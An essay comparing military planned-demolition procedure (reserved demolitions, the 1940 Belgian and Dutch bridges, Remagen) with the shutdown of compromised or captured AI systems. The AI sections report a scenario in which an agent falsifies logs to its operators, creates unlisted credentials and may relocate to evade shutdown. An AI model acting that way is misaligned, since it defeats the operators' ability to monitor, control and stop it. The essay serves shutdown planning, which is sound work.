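# Lessons from planned demolition and denial for shutting down compromised or captured AI systems

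## What a denial plan is and what shutting down an AI system involves

Denial is the military term for destroying, disabling or removing one's own assets so that an opponent cannot use them. States have prepared to deny an enemy their own bridges, oil fields, factories and codes, sometimes years before the enemy approached. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar problem. Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, and essential services increasingly rely on these models. If a model escapes its operators' control, or a hostile party takes over the data centre where it runs, somebody has to be able to stop it.

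The owners of a bridge and of an AI model face the same problem. They have to keep the asset usable until the last moment and then reliably make it useless to someone else. A retreating army needs its bridge until its last vehicle has crossed, but must destroy it before the first enemy vehicle arrives, which may be only minutes later. If the army cared only about stopping the enemy, it could destroy the bridge today. The difficulty, and most of the procedure armies have developed to handle it, comes from needing to keep the bridge usable as well as deny it to the enemy.

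### Preliminary and reserved demolitions

NATO's glossary (2019) defines a denial measure as an action that hinders or prevents the enemy's use of space, personnel or facilities. The means it lists include destruction, removal, contamination and obstruction. A crew that drives a locomotive away, for example, denies it to the enemy as fully as a crew that wrecks it.

Armies have tended to treat destruction as the last resort. A US Army field manual, reproduced in Lone Sentry's *Destruction of Equipment*, allows it only after troops have tried every way of saving or salvaging the material. The permitted purposes include keeping the enemy from capturing equipment intact or using it against its former owners, and keeping enemy intelligence from learning how it works. The last is probably the hardest to achieve, because an engineer can still learn something from wreckage, and information, unlike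 a bridge, may have a second copy elsewhere.

The two main kinds of demolition differ in who decides when to fire. Engineers may fire a preliminary demolition as soon as they have finished preparing it, because they already have permission. For a reserved demolition, a named commander keeps the firing authority, which is the right to order that the plan go ahead. NATO allows a target to be reserved for several reasons, including that it is vital to the wider plan, that the structure is important in itself, or that the troops may have to fire the demolition with the enemy in front of them. Engineers can therefore destroy a side road that nobody needs any more as soon as the charges are ready, but they must wait for the commander's order to destroy the main bridge on the line of retreat.

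The US Army's engineer manual *Combined Arms Obstacle Integration* (1994) gives the example of an armoured cavalry regiment withdrawing under pressure through a division's sector. If someone closes the route too early, the regiment slows down or stops with the enemy behind it. The corps commander can guard against this by reserving control over particular sites, such as the bridges over a major river, or over every obstacle along the withdrawal route.

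Reserving a demolition ties up a fighting unit to protect the site and engineers to fire the charges. The US Army therefore expects the commander to conclude that the obstacle matters more than whatever those troops could achieve elsewhere. Staff also have to check that troops can still cover the spot with fire after the explosion, since an undisturbed enemy will clear the obstacle or build a way round it.

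### How a reserved demolition works

A 1999 NATO agreement, *Orders for the Demolition Guard Commander and Demolition Firing Party Commander (Non-Nuclear)*, standardises how commanders issue these orders, and the American manual implements it for US units. The procedure divides the job among three people.

The authorising commander decides that the demolition is needed, sets the conditions for firing it and chooses the code word. Normally the decision to fire remains his until he sends that word. He may be some distance from the bridge and much senior to anyone on it. For some weapons, authority starts much higher. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (2016), permission for American forces to use mines originates with the President.

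The demolition guard is the force that protects the site. NATO requires it to keep the target out of enemy hands until the order to fire arrives, and then to keep holding it until the demolition has succeeded. The guard commander has operational command of everyone at the site, including the engineers, and passes on the order to fire.

The firing commander, usually an engineer sergeant or corporal, leads the firing party, which has technical responsibility for the demolition. He fires when the guard commander tells him to. One person can hold both posts at a small site that doesn't need a separate engineer expert. Otherwise, the decision to destroy the bridge belongs to someone elsewhere, not to the people who know how to do it. This prevents a nervous engineer from destroying the bridge on his own initiative, but it also means that two messages have to get through before he can fire.

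How quickly the firing party can respond depends on the state of readiness, meaning how much remains to be done before the charges can be fired. NATO recognises two states for a target that engineers have already charged. In state 1, "safe", the charges are in place but the detonators are not, and the means of firing is unconnected. In state 2, "armed", everything is installed and the charges can be fired immediately. Keeping a target in the safe state delays firing when time is shortest, but makes an error much less likely to cause an explosion.

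The enemy may attack before the code word to fire arrives. The demolition order covers this case with emergency firing orders, which give the authorising commander two options. He can withhold authority to fire without the code word, whatever happens, or he can let the guard commander fire on his own initiative under stated conditions, for instance if the enemy is about to capture the site, if a certain hour passes, or if friendly or enemy troops make a particular move. According to the US Army manual, withholding authority risks the enemy destroying the guard while the bridge still stands, and granting it risks the guard firing too soon and spoiling a later operation. The manual recommends neither option and leaves the commander to weigh the risks and write a clear order.

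The guard commander must be able to tell when those conditions are met. If the order depends on an event he cannot see, such as enemy troops reaching a village several kilometres away, he must agree beforehand with the authorising commander how the news will reach him. If it depends on imminent capture, he has to estimate how many men he can lose and still hold the site long enough for the firing party to finish. He also needs to know how many friendly vehicles are due, how to recognise them and how long they take to cross, so that he can tell when the last one is over.

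The guard and firing party rehearse to learn how long each step takes. They practise with more than one means of communication, such as wire and radio, and in darkness, smoke and fog. They also rehearse the backup plan. The guard commander then uses the times to choose a decision point, ideally a marked spot on the enemy's line of approach. Suppose that passing the order takes one minute, firing takes four, and the enemy column moves at 24 kilometres an hour. The column covers two kilometres in those five minutes, so the spot must be at least that far away. If the commander can't see it in fog, he will need another one.

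Plans also change while they are being carried out. In *Reserved Demolitions*, a British Army training film held by the Imperial War Museums, a corps in an invented war retreats across a river by two bridges. An air attack destroys one, and the staff quickly rewrite the orders for the other, which is now the only way across. Plans also need a rule for cancelling orders. Under *Emergency Destruction*, the American instructions for ammunition depots, the decision to destroy rests with a division commander or someone more senior, who may delegate it. Once the order is given, only the commander who gave it or a higher authority may revoke it.

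### Failure on demand and false firing

Deciding how to handle emergency orders involves a trade-off between two errors. A failure on demand occurs when a measure does not work after somebody rightly orders it. A false firing occurs when the measure goes ahead by accident, through deception or because of a mistaken judgement. Precautions against one error often make the other more likely, so it helps to quantify the trade-off.

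Take the decision first. Let C be the cost of a needless shutdown, L the loss from failing to act when the threat is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting wastes C with probability 1 − p. Holding back loses L with probability p. Acting is the better bet once pL is larger than (1 − p)C, so the threshold is

p* = C / (C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%. On these figures, a commander who always fired at 1% would be wrong 99 times in 100 but would do no worse overall than one who held back, because the loss he prevented in the one case would equal the combined harm of the 99 mistakes. Raising C from 1 to 11 raises the threshold to 10%. Much weaker evidence can therefore justify a measure that the owner can undo, such as removing key parts (paralysis), than one that destroys the target. The threshold is just as sensitive to L, which is usually a guess. Lowering L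 from 99 to 9 while C stays at 1 also raises it to 10%.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which the commander often has. Keep C = 1 and L = 99, and suppose he puts the chance of a real threat at 2%, twice the threshold, but a scout's report due in ten minutes will show whether the threat is real. Firing now has an expected loss of 0.98. Waiting does harm only if the threat is real and the enemy takes the bridge before the report arrives. If the chance of that, given a real threat, is one in ten, waiting has an expected loss of about 0.2, so he should wait. Waiting remains the better choice until that chance reaches about one half. Commanders reserve a demolition for this reason, since the guard lowers the risk of waiting and so gives them time to get better information.

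Equipment involves the same trade-off. Suppose a firing circuit fails 10% of the time. Adding a second circuit that can set off the charges on its own cuts the chance that both fail to 1%, provided the failures are independent. They are seldom entirely independent, because the same flood, shellburst or badly trained crew can make both circuits fail. If 3 of the 10 percentage points come from a shared cause, the chance of losing both is about 3.5%, of which 3% comes from the shared cause and roughly 0.5% from two separate failures. A third circuit barely helps, since the shared 3% remains. Beyond that point, money is better spent on making the backup different in kind from the original.

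Every extra circuit is also one more thing that can go off by itself. If each circuit has a 0.1% chance of firing falsely in a year, two circuits that stand ready for 30 years (60 circuit-years) have about a 6% chance of at least one false firing. A country with a hundred such bridges should expect around six accidents in that time. If the circuits can fire falsely only when armed, keeping them disarmed for eleven months of every twelve cuts the risk per bridge to about 0.5%, but the owner then needs time to arm them before use. The designer can instead require both circuits to agree before the charges fire. A single false signal then does no harm, but either circuit can block a proper order, so the chance of failure on demand rises from 10% for a single circuit to 19%.

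### The parts of an AI service and who controls them

Unlike a bridge, which is one object with one owner, an AI service is a chain of parts that all need electricity and may belong to half a dozen companies. When a nurse types a question into a hospital's AI assistant, the software checks her account and sends the question over a network to a data centre. Chips there hold a copy of the model weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model. The chips use the weights to compute an answer, a process called inference, and the answer travels back over the network. An AI agent works in the same way, except that its output may be an action, such as logging in to another computer or making a payment.

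The developer trained the model. The deployer uses it to serve customers or its own staff. A cloud provider rents out the chips, and a data centre operator runs the building, sometimes as a colocation site where many tenants keep their own machines. One large firm can fill all of these roles. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out a six-step ladder of responses to an out-of-control agent and names the firms able to act at each step. These firms divide control roughly as follows.

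| Part of the service | Who usually controls it | What stopping it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and any licensee with a copy | Deleting or locking a copy ends the use of that copy only |
| Inference | The developer or deployer, whichever runs the software | Ends all answers and actions from that installation |
| User accounts and credentials | The developer, deployer and cloud provider | Shuts out the people and programs that log in with them |
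| Chips | The cloud provider or another owner | Takes computing capacity away from whatever runs on them |
| Building | The data centre operator | Stops the work of every tenant, AI or not |
| Network | Carriers, internet exchanges and the colocation operator | Isolates the model, which may keep running inside |
| Power | The utility and grid operator outside, the data centre operator inside | Stops everything, once any backup supply has run out |

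Measures near the top of the table are precise but depend on the software carrying out commands. Those near the bottom are less precise and also cut off service to other tenants, which makes C larger.

Asking the developer to shut down an AI system does not always work. Colgan and colleagues describe a developer that licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Those machines can also be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible.

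Which of these controls still work depends heavily on what has gone wrong. An AI system is compromised when it acts outside its operators' control or under an intruder's. A data centre is captured when a hostile party takes over its premises or management. Either can happen without the other.

Compromise without an intruder is close to "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses that term for situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition and distinguish loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary breakdowns, arguing that both of those have an owner whom the authorities can order to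 act. An intruder who hijacks a model falls outside the RAND definition, but leaves the legitimate operators in much the same position, since they still have the building and the switches but cannot control the software.

Their trouble is knowing when to use the switches. In the Brown scenario, the agent gives the firm falsified logs for weeks, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. Anyone estimating p would be relying on evidence the agent had written. The agent also creates more credentials for itself, and no complete list of its access exists. Real agents have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators. Better evidence would not be enough on its own, because somebody must also decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act on. The commander of a demolition guard has his conditions in writing, but Somani and colleagues found no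 clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among companies' published safety frameworks.

The capture of a data centre may be obvious, for instance if there are armed men in the lobby or a new manager takes orders from somewhere else. The model may still work perfectly, but for the captors. The owner has lost control inside the building, including the off switch and the staff who would press it. The owner can still act from outside through the accounts, the network, the grid connection and, if the chips need one to run, a renewable operating licence. None of these controls retrieves the weights, so if the captors have copied them to another site, cutting the power to the original site denies them only the machines there.

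The comparison with a bridge is limited because a compromised AI system may be able to move to other machines. Colgan and colleagues analyze only agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and add that some seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. They think that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

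## The Belgian and Dutch bridges of May 1940

Germany invaded Belgium and the Netherlands, both neutral, at dawn on 10 May 1940. Both countries had prepared their main river and canal bridges for demolition and had some hours of warning. They destroyed most of the bridges in time, but the few they failed to destroy mattered a great deal. The reasons differed from bridge to bridge, so these cases help distinguish the ways a reserved demolition can fail.

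The German ground attack began at 05:35 German time, which was 04:35 in Belgium and 03:55 in the Netherlands. Times from here on are local.

### Three bridges on the Albert Canal

The Albert Canal was one of Belgium's main lines of defence. Near Maastricht it ran through a cutting about 40 metres wide, with the water some 20 metres below ground level. Three bridges crossed it there, at Veldwezelt, Vroenhoven and Kanne. Leenders explains in *Het verhaal van Bunker M te Vroenhoven*, a local history of the bunker at the middle bridge, that an enemy who took the bridges intact could drive inland and attack the forts around Liège from behind.

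The Belgians had placed charges on all three bridges. A bunker beside each bridge housed the firing mechanism, which at Vroenhoven was a fuse that somebody had to light by hand. Thirteen men, including the sentries, guarded the Vroenhoven bridge. They were border cyclists, frontier troops under Captain Giddelo, who had his headquarters in a barracks at Lanaken. The 7th Infantry Division held the surrounding canal bank but did not control the bridges.

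Raúl M., in *the Albert Canal*, a forum compilation from Belgian and German histories, lists four levels of firing authority:

1. The high command could order the bridges destroyed through a post at Hasselt, which relayed the order to Lanaken.
2. The commander of I Corps could order it once he was certain that the Germans had crossed the German–Dutch border.
3. Giddelo could order it once he was certain that they had crossed the Dutch–Belgian border.
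4. The man in charge at each bridge could fire if the enemy threatened it directly.

Leenders gives a shorter chain: the King, then Giddelo, then the platoon commander or the senior man in the bunker. In his account, the last of these could decide for himself only if the enemy was actually approaching with tanks or similar forces and trying to cross, which is a much narrower condition. Leenders is also more specific than Raúl M. about Jean Jottrand, the commander of the nearby fort of Eben-Emael, who had authority over the bridges at Kanne and Lanaye but not over those at Vroenhoven and Veldwezelt.

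The alarm reached the Belgian troops shortly after midnight, and at 01:00 Giddelo told the bridge posts to prepare for firing. They had more than three hours to get ready. The planners had expected the enemy to come by road and cross the two borders in turn, with each crossing authorizing a more junior commander to order the firing. The Germans instead sent 42 gliders carrying about 440 men to the fort and the three bridges, timed to land before the ground troops crossed any border.

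The gliders landed at Vroenhoven at about 04:15. (Raúl M. puts the attack at 04:00, but the German landing times he gives convert to 04:15 and 04:20.) They made no noise, and nobody there had heard of troops arriving by glider. The soldiers had heard Dutch anti-aircraft fire a little earlier and concluded that the Netherlands was the target. One sentry took the circling gliders for aircraft in distress. A gendarme saw smoke, thought one of them was on fire and ran over to arrest the crew, who shot him in the legs.

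At about the same time, German aircraft bombed the barracks at Lanaken. They destroyed the telephone room and killed Giddelo, along with five soldiers according to TracesOfWar's *Memorial Border Cyclists Unit-Lanaken*. The high command's order also had to pass through Lanaken, so the bombing removed the first level of authority as well as the third. The platoon commander for Vroenhoven, who should have been the senior man at the bridge, was in the barracks that morning too. I Corps still existed, but it had authority only once ground troops crossed the German–Dutch border. That happened too late, at 04:35, the same minute the Germans at Veldwezelt reported that they had taken the bridge.

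That left a sergeant at each bunker. At Veldwezelt the attackers blew in the steel door and killed all but one of the garrison, and Raúl M. records no attempt to fire the charges. At Vroenhoven Sergeant Pieter Crauwels had a little longer. He tried to telephone Giddelo but could not get through. After debating the matter with one of his corporals, he decided to destroy the bridge himself, sent most of his men down to the cellar and lit the fuse. A German lance-corporal named Stenzel saw it burning and tore it away.

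The accounts disagree in places. Raúl M. writes in one passage that an attacker cut the fuse and in another that Stenzel removed the detonators. Leenders writes that the barracks took the direct hit after Crauwels had started trying to telephone, so the bombs may not be what stopped the call. But both agree that the guard at Vroenhoven tried to destroy the bridge and was too late by no more than the time a fuse takes to burn.

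The Kanne bridge crossed the same canal, and the Germans had assigned it ten gliders, about as many as each of the others. As the gliders approached, their pilots saw the bridge explode. Jottrand, whose authority did not depend on Lanaken, had given the order from the fort before the glider troops attacking it could stop him. He only narrowly managed this, since the Germans targeted him and Giddelo at the same time. But because the Belgians had split the authority between two officers in two places, they did not lose all three bridges when they lost one officer.

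The Germans at Kanne signalled that engineers could make the crossing passable, but they had lost 22 dead, compared with 8 at Veldwezelt and 7 at Vroenhoven. Belgian infantry were still holding their positions nearby late that night. The Belgians could not make up for the missed demolitions at the other two bridges. According to Weapons and Warfare, they asked the British and French on 10 May to attack the captured bridges, but both were busy bombing German road convoys. On 11 May Belgium sent its own light bombers. One aircraft hit a bridge with three bombs but did no significant damage, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 89334*, and the Germans shot down both that aircraft and the one accompanying it. Two of the 7th Division's regiments had collapsed by that morning. On 13 May *Dauntless Defence* reported a statement in which the Belgian prime minister linked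 the German crossing of the canal to the failure to blow up two bridges.

### Maastricht and Gennep

The German 4th Panzer Division was supposed to drive over the captured bridges on the Albert Canal, but it first had to cross the River Meuse at Maastricht. Special troops, some in disguise, went ahead to seize the Maastricht bridges, but the Dutch spotted them and blew the bridges up. *Military Operations in the Netherlands from 10th-17th May, 1940* (Doorman, 1944), an account by a Dutch staff colonel in wartime London, says that the armour got across only during the night of 10–11 May, after German engineers had built a heavy pontoon bridge. For most of a day, the Germans held two intact bridges over the canal but had no tanks to send across them. The delay in effect gave the Belgians a second chance at their own bridges, but they could not use it.

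Blown bridges delayed infantry for much less time. South of Venlo the Germans had a pontoon bridge over the Meuse by 09:15, a little over five hours after the attack began. Doorman puts the delay along the whole Dutch river line at four to six hours, including the delay caused by machine-gunners in the casemates (small concrete forts) on the far bank. The demolitions affected German supplies for longer, because the supplies had to cross the rivers without permanent bridges.

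At Gennep, about 100 kilometres downstream, the Germans captured the only Meuse bridge in the southern provinces that the Dutch failed to destroy that morning. It carried a railway and was about 300 metres long according to *Ritterkreuz award ceremony for Wilhelm* (2024), or 400 according to Weapons and Warfare's *Siegfried Grabert*. A Lieutenant Walther led the raiding party, which probably numbered no more than a dozen. Three of them were Dutch-speaking interpreters dressed as Dutch military police, and Algra and Algra's *Dispereert niet* (1956) describes them as escorting supposed prisoners. According to TracesOfWar's *Location Former Rail Bridge Maas River*, a telephone call was warning the guard of an imminent attack just as the party walked up. But he took the disguised men for Dutch police, and the Germans overpowered him, then used the same trick at the far end.

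By about 04:00, minutes after the invasion began, a German armoured train was crossing the bridge, followed by a trainload of infantry. It then crossed a viaduct at Beugen, which the Dutch had prepared for demolition as a second line but also failed to blow up, and stopped behind the Peel-Raam position, the next Dutch defensive line. The infantry got out, attacked the casemates from the rear, and had taken several by 07:30. The bridge's value is clear from what happened to German troops in the sector between Mook and Gennep, who tried to cross the Meuse without one. They made five attempts between 05:00 and 09:00, and the Dutch repelled them all.

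The Dutch abandoned the Peel-Raam position that night, partly because of Gennep and partly because the high command had decided a few days earlier to use the line only for delay and had withdrawn most of its garrison. But Doorman thought every extra hour there might keep more of the south in friendly hands until French and British troops could arrive, and the train shortened the defence by many hours.

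Doorman says in one place that the Germans surprised the guard at Gennep and in another that there was negligence at the bridge. Other guards did better. Algra and Algra report that the same ruse failed at Buggenum and Venlo, where the Dutch blew the bridges. They also date the first shots of the invasion to 01:45, when Dutch soldiers near Roermond ran into a small group of disguised Germans who were after the bridge there. The Dutch therefore had evidence of the method more than two hours before the train crossed at Gennep, but either no warning reached the guard or it didn't help him.

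### Moerdijk, the bridges the Dutch meant to keep

The road and railway bridges at Moerdijk crossed the Hollandsch Diep, a wide estuary on the southern edge of "Fortress Holland". This was the area around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague that the Dutch meant to hold longest. German parachutists took both bridges undamaged early on the morning of 10 May. Time's *World War* reported soon afterwards that either nobody had set the charge or nobody had fired it.

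The main reason was a decision that General Winkelman, the Dutch commander-in-chief, had made three days earlier, on 7 May. After a warning from Berlin, he raised the army's readiness, and engineers fitted fuses to the charges on all the bridges facing Germany that did not yet have electric firing. De Jong writes in *Neutraal*, a volume of the Dutch state's history of the war, that Winkelman left out the southern front, so the charges on the bridges at Moerdijk, Keizersveer, Heusden and Hedel could not be fired. When a staff officer named Wilson pointed out the gap, Winkelman said he already knew. The Light Division (a mobile force of cyclists and motorised troops) and the Third Army Corps had to retreat over those bridges, and he was determined that nobody should panic and blow them up too soon. The commander of Fortress Holland, still worried, also telephoned and got the same explanation.

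The story rests on Wilson's memory almost twenty years later, and he had an obvious interest in having been right. But the general's reasoning fits both the written plans and the way the army had arranged the defence of the bridges. According to *The Battle at the Southern Front of the Fortress of Holland* (1963), a Dutch official account, the battalion meant to defend Moerdijk was on guard duty elsewhere in the south and had to carry out several other demolitions before taking up its position. Until then only small detachments watched the bridges. The southern front had no commander of its own, because no suitable senior officer was available, and its two sector commanders answered directly to The Hague. The commander of Fortress Holland thought the front was far enough from Germany for him to alert the troops in time. Doorman, writing in 1944, blamed surprise and "traitors", but the official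 summary of 1963 mentions only surprise by parachutists. The bridges had no fuses, so treachery is not needed to explain their loss.

The Dutch then tried to destroy the bridges with old 15-centimetre guns, but a full day of shelling left them passable. French mechanised troops reached the south bank on 11 May, but German bombers drove them off. Late on 12 May, German radio announced that armoured forces had joined the parachutists at Moerdijk. This link-up opened the road towards Rotterdam, and the Netherlands capitulated on 14 May.

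For most of those bridges, Winkelman was right not to have the fuses fitted. On 10 May the Third Army Corps retreated by daylight along the road from 's-Hertogenbosch to Zaltbommel, which crosses the Meuse at Hedel, and along a second route with pontoon bridges. Part of the Light Division crossed the bridge at Keizersveer. Both formations got back with hardly any losses. By Doorman's figures, they made up 26 of the 96 battalions intended for the main battle. If the fuses had been fitted, a sergeant who panicked and blew the Hedel bridge too early could have put a large part of the army at risk.

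At Moerdijk, by contrast, only the motorised part of the Light Division had orders to retreat that way, and when its staff heard that the Germans held the bridges, they sent it by Keizersveer instead. The army needed Moerdijk least but took its greatest risk there. Winkelman seems to have made one decision for four bridges, although the consequences of losing each one to a mistake were quite different.

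### Whether the guard should have been free to fire

Belgium lost two bridges because it lost Giddelo. The men at the bridges had the authority to blow them up themselves, at least if the enemy threatened them directly, but they didn't have enough time. The sentry at Vroenhoven noticed the first glider at about 04:20, and fifteen minutes later Veldwezelt was in German hands. Crauwels had perhaps ten or fifteen minutes in all, and he spent some of them on the telephone and some arguing. That is to be expected of a sergeant who is about to blow up a national road on his own responsibility while, as far as he knows, his country is still at peace.

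Broadening the conditions for firing the charges might have helped more than letting a lower rank make the decision. If his orders had told him to fire as soon as armed strangers landed within sight of the bridge, he could have skipped the call and might have saved several minutes, when the fuse needed only a little more time. At Veldwezelt, the attackers landed almost on top of the bunker, so probably no wording of the orders would have been enough.

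Giving a guard more freedom to decide also gives the enemy more reason to deceive him. At Gennep the Germans could walk up to the man who made the decision, so they did not need to cut a telephone line or kill a captain. The Dutch succeeded against the same trick at Buggenum and Venlo, so local judgement sometimes worked, but a plan that relies on every guard seeing through a disguise will lose some bridges.

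A guard with full discretion might also have blown a bridge on a false alarm. De Jong counts warnings of a German attack on almost every day of the week that began on 5 May, including one that named Wednesday 8 May, when nothing happened. Doorman mentions several earlier alerts during the winter. Suppose that such a guard had a 1% chance of firing the charges wrongly on a night of alarm. (The figure is invented, but it doesn't seem high for tired conscripts who have heard that parachutists may come.) For Winkelman's four southern bridges over the three nights from 7 to 10 May, that makes twelve chances and a risk of about 11% of losing at least one bridge. That risk might have been acceptable at Moerdijk, but probably not at Hedel, where an army corps was still on the wrong side of the river.

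Winkelman also had options between leaving the bridge without fuses and letting a sergeant decide when to blow it. He could have had the fuses fitted at Moerdijk and kept the firing authority with a named officer nearby, much as Jottrand held it for Kanne. Or he could have moved the missing battalion to the bridge when he raised the alert on 7 May, which would have gained time without making a mistaken firing more likely.

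## Remagen in 1945 and the roads out of Crimea in 2022

In mid-October 1944 an American bomb hit the Rhine bridge at Cologne-Mülheim and set off the demolition charges that German engineers had fitted to it. The Germans lost a bridge they still needed, months before any Allied soldier reached the river there. According to Kamenir, writing for Warfare History Network, Hitler ordered his troops to remove the charges from all their other bridges and had the officers he held responsible court-martialled.

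*A Rhine Bridge at Remagen*, MacDonald's chapter in the US Army's official history, sets out the rules that followed Mülheim. Engineers could fit charges only once the front had come within eight kilometres of a bridge, and could attach the igniters only when demolition seemed unavoidable. The officer with tactical responsibility for the area had to give written orders both to prepare the demolition and to fire the charges. Kamenir's account implies that these rules came soon after Mülheim, but MacDonald writes that they reached Remagen only a few days before the engineers there had to apply them.

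Keeping charges off a bridge prevents a repeat of Mülheim, since a bomb cannot set off explosive that is still in a store. Requiring a written order would not have saved the Mülheim bridge, which the Germans had just lost without anyone ordering it blown. That requirement protects against two other real dangers, a nervous officer and a false message.

### Remagen on 7 March 1945

The Ludendorff bridge at Remagen, upstream of Cologne and Bonn, was a railway bridge about 325 metres long. German engineers planned its demolition in 1938. An electric circuit, with its cable protected by a thick steel pipe, would fire the main charges. If the circuit failed, somebody could light a cord by hand to set off a separate group of emergency charges. At the end of 1944, the engineers added a plan to blow a ditch across the western approach, to hold up tanks while they demolished the bridge. On the evening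 of 6 March 1945, after four days' work, they finished laying planks over the rails so that retreating German vehicles could cross.

Four groups shared the site. Captain Bratge was combat commander of the area, but could command everyone there only in an emergency. Captain Friesenhahn commanded the engineers. The anti-aircraft officer answered to neither of them, and the local militia took orders from Nazi party officials. One general, Botsch, understood this arrangement, but on the afternoon of 6 March his superiors moved him to another corps without giving him time to brief his successor. That evening Bratge tried to reach Botsch's headquarters for help, not knowing it had left. The officer sent to tell him walked into American lines.

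At about 01:00 on 7 March, responsibility for Remagen passed to another corps, most of whose troops were still 35 miles (56 kilometres) from the Rhine. Its commander sent his adjutant, Major Scheller, with eight men and a radio to make sure the bridge was ready for demolition. Scheller lost the vehicle carrying the radio in the dark, made a long detour for petrol, and arrived at 11:15. Bratge checked his papers and gladly handed over to him. Scheller thus took over the authority to order the demolition less than five hours before he had to use it. He had no radio and had never seen the bridge before that day.

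An American armoured column had set out at 08:20 from a town about 13 kilometres away. Shortly before 13:00 its leading platoon came out of the woods above Remagen and saw the bridge still standing. The Americans had thought this so unlikely that they had made no plan for it. Scheller received reports that they were on the heights, but he delayed the demolition because an artillery captain had told him that a battalion was on its way to the bridge with its guns. He did not want to strand combat troops and guns that Germany could not easily replace. Armies reserve demolitions for exactly this situation, in which their own troops still need to cross.

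At 15:15 the American commander, General Hoge, heard that a civilian had said the Germans would blow the bridge at 16:00. The Germans had no such timetable, but the story made him hurry his men. As they neared the bridge at around 16:00, Friesenhahn fired the ditch charge on his own initiative. He then had to cross the bridge to get the order for the main demolition, since Scheller and Bratge were in a railway tunnel at the far end. On the way, a tank shell knocked him unconscious for fifteen minutes.

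When he reached the tunnel, Bratge told him to get the order from Scheller. Scheller approved, but Bratge waited while a lieutenant wrote down its exact wording and time. Bratge then went outside and shouted to Friesenhahn to fire. Friesenhahn asked for the order in writing, as the rules required, but gave way to save time.

Friesenhahn turned the key three times and nothing happened. Machine-gun and tank fire made it impossible to send out a repair party, so a sergeant volunteered to run onto the bridge and light the cord to the emergency charges. They exploded, but the bridge lifted and settled back on its piers. American infantry ran across along the footpaths, while engineers behind them cut every wire they could find. By 16:30 their division was telephoning the news to corps headquarters. The events from the ditch charge onwards had taken about half an hour, and Friesenhahn had been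 unconscious for half of that time.

### Why the bridge stayed up

Much of this story comes from Ken Hechler, a US Army historian on whom MacDonald relies heavily. Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler (2023), a local yearbook, describes how Hechler went back to Remagen in 1954 and, with the mayor's help, traced many of the Germans who had been there. One was Bratge, whom a German court had sentenced to death over the bridge. He therefore had good reason to remember the delays as other people's fault.

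Some facts seem secure. The circuit passed a test shortly before Friesenhahn used it, then failed. The emergency charges went off. They wrecked the upstream truss, one of the two steel frames that carried the deck, and tore holes in the planking, but the downstream truss held. The backup worked because it used a different kind of mechanism from the circuit it replaced, but its charges were not enough to bring down the bridge.

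Nobody knows what broke the circuit. Most of the Germans who knew the events thought an American shell, probably from a tank, had cut the main cable. MacDonald thinks sabotage by a German soldier or a foreign labourer is hard to rule out. The Americans did not investigate immediately. Their engineers had cut so many wires that one earlier break would have been hard to identify, and the bridge later fell into the river.

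The placement and quality of the explosive may also have mattered. Popular histories often say that French engineers had filled the bridge's built-in demolition chambers with cement after the First World War, and that Friesenhahn received only about half the explosive he had asked for, of a weaker industrial type. MacDonald mentions neither. If true, these stories would help explain why a truss survived, but not why the circuit failed.

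The German safety rules did harm mainly by delaying the attempt to blow the bridge. If a tank shell cut the cable, the circuit probably still worked until the tanks came within range, and Scheller could have destroyed the bridge at any point in the three hours after the Americans appeared on the heights. If a saboteur cut it, an earlier attempt would have revealed the fault while a repair party could still go out.

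The eight-kilometre limit shortened the time the engineers had to prepare. At its speed that day, the American column would cover eight kilometres in a little under three hours. The engineers had to fit the charges in that time, while retreating troops and horse-drawn guns jammed the bridge, and they were still working when Scheller arrived. They needed a certain number of hours, and a fixed distance gives fewer hours the faster the enemy moves, so a limit that depended on the enemy's speed would have suited them better.

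Delaying the igniters left more work to the end, when mistakes are most likely. The written order probably added only a few minutes, but by then the tanks were already firing at the bridge. Friesenhahn could blow the ditch himself, but only the officer with tactical responsibility could order the bridge blown, so Friesenhahn had to cross 300 metres of it under fire to get permission. The longest delay, though, came from Scheller's own decision to wait for the guns, which no rule required.

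The rules also protected a bridge the Germans still needed, and their troops were retreating over it on the morning of 7 March. Allied bombing had put the bridge out of use for fifteen days in late 1944. If charges had been fitted then, one of those bombs might have set them off, as a bomb did at Mülheim. The mistake was to keep applying so many precautions at once when the Americans were a few hours away and capture had become a greater risk than accidental demolition.

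### What crossed, and who paid for it

American engineers patched the planking that the Germans had laid for vehicles to cross the bridge, and around midnight nine tanks crossed. A tank destroyer then got stuck in a hole and blocked other vehicles until 05:30. Even so, almost 8,000 men crossed in the first 24 hours.

The Germans had failed to demolish the bridge before losing it, and now had to attack it from outside. In nine days they sent 367 aircraft against it and the floating bridges and ferries nearby. They also tried a giant howitzer, eleven V-2 rockets and seven swimmers with explosives. None of these brought it down. The Americans had two floating bridges open by midnight on 11 March and closed the railway bridge for repairs on the 13th. On 17 March the remaining truss gave way, killing 28 of the engineers working on it and injuring 93. By then its loss made no difference to the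 fighting. MacDonald doubts that the capture did much to shorten the war, since Germany would have lost anyway, perhaps just as soon.

Hitler convened a special three-man tribunal that largely ignored legal procedure. It condemned Scheller, two engineer majors named Strobel and Kraft, an anti-aircraft lieutenant named Peters and, in his absence, Bratge. The military communiqué reproduced in *Remagen Bridge was abandoned due to negligence and cowardice* announced that the first four were already dead. Stars and Stripes, the American forces' newspaper, later counted three executions, but the communiqué names all four men. Bratge survived because the Americans had captured him. The tribunal acquitted Friesenhahn, who was also a prisoner. Even at Bonn, where the Germans destroyed the bridge, a court martial stripped the local commander of his rank, and he shot himself.

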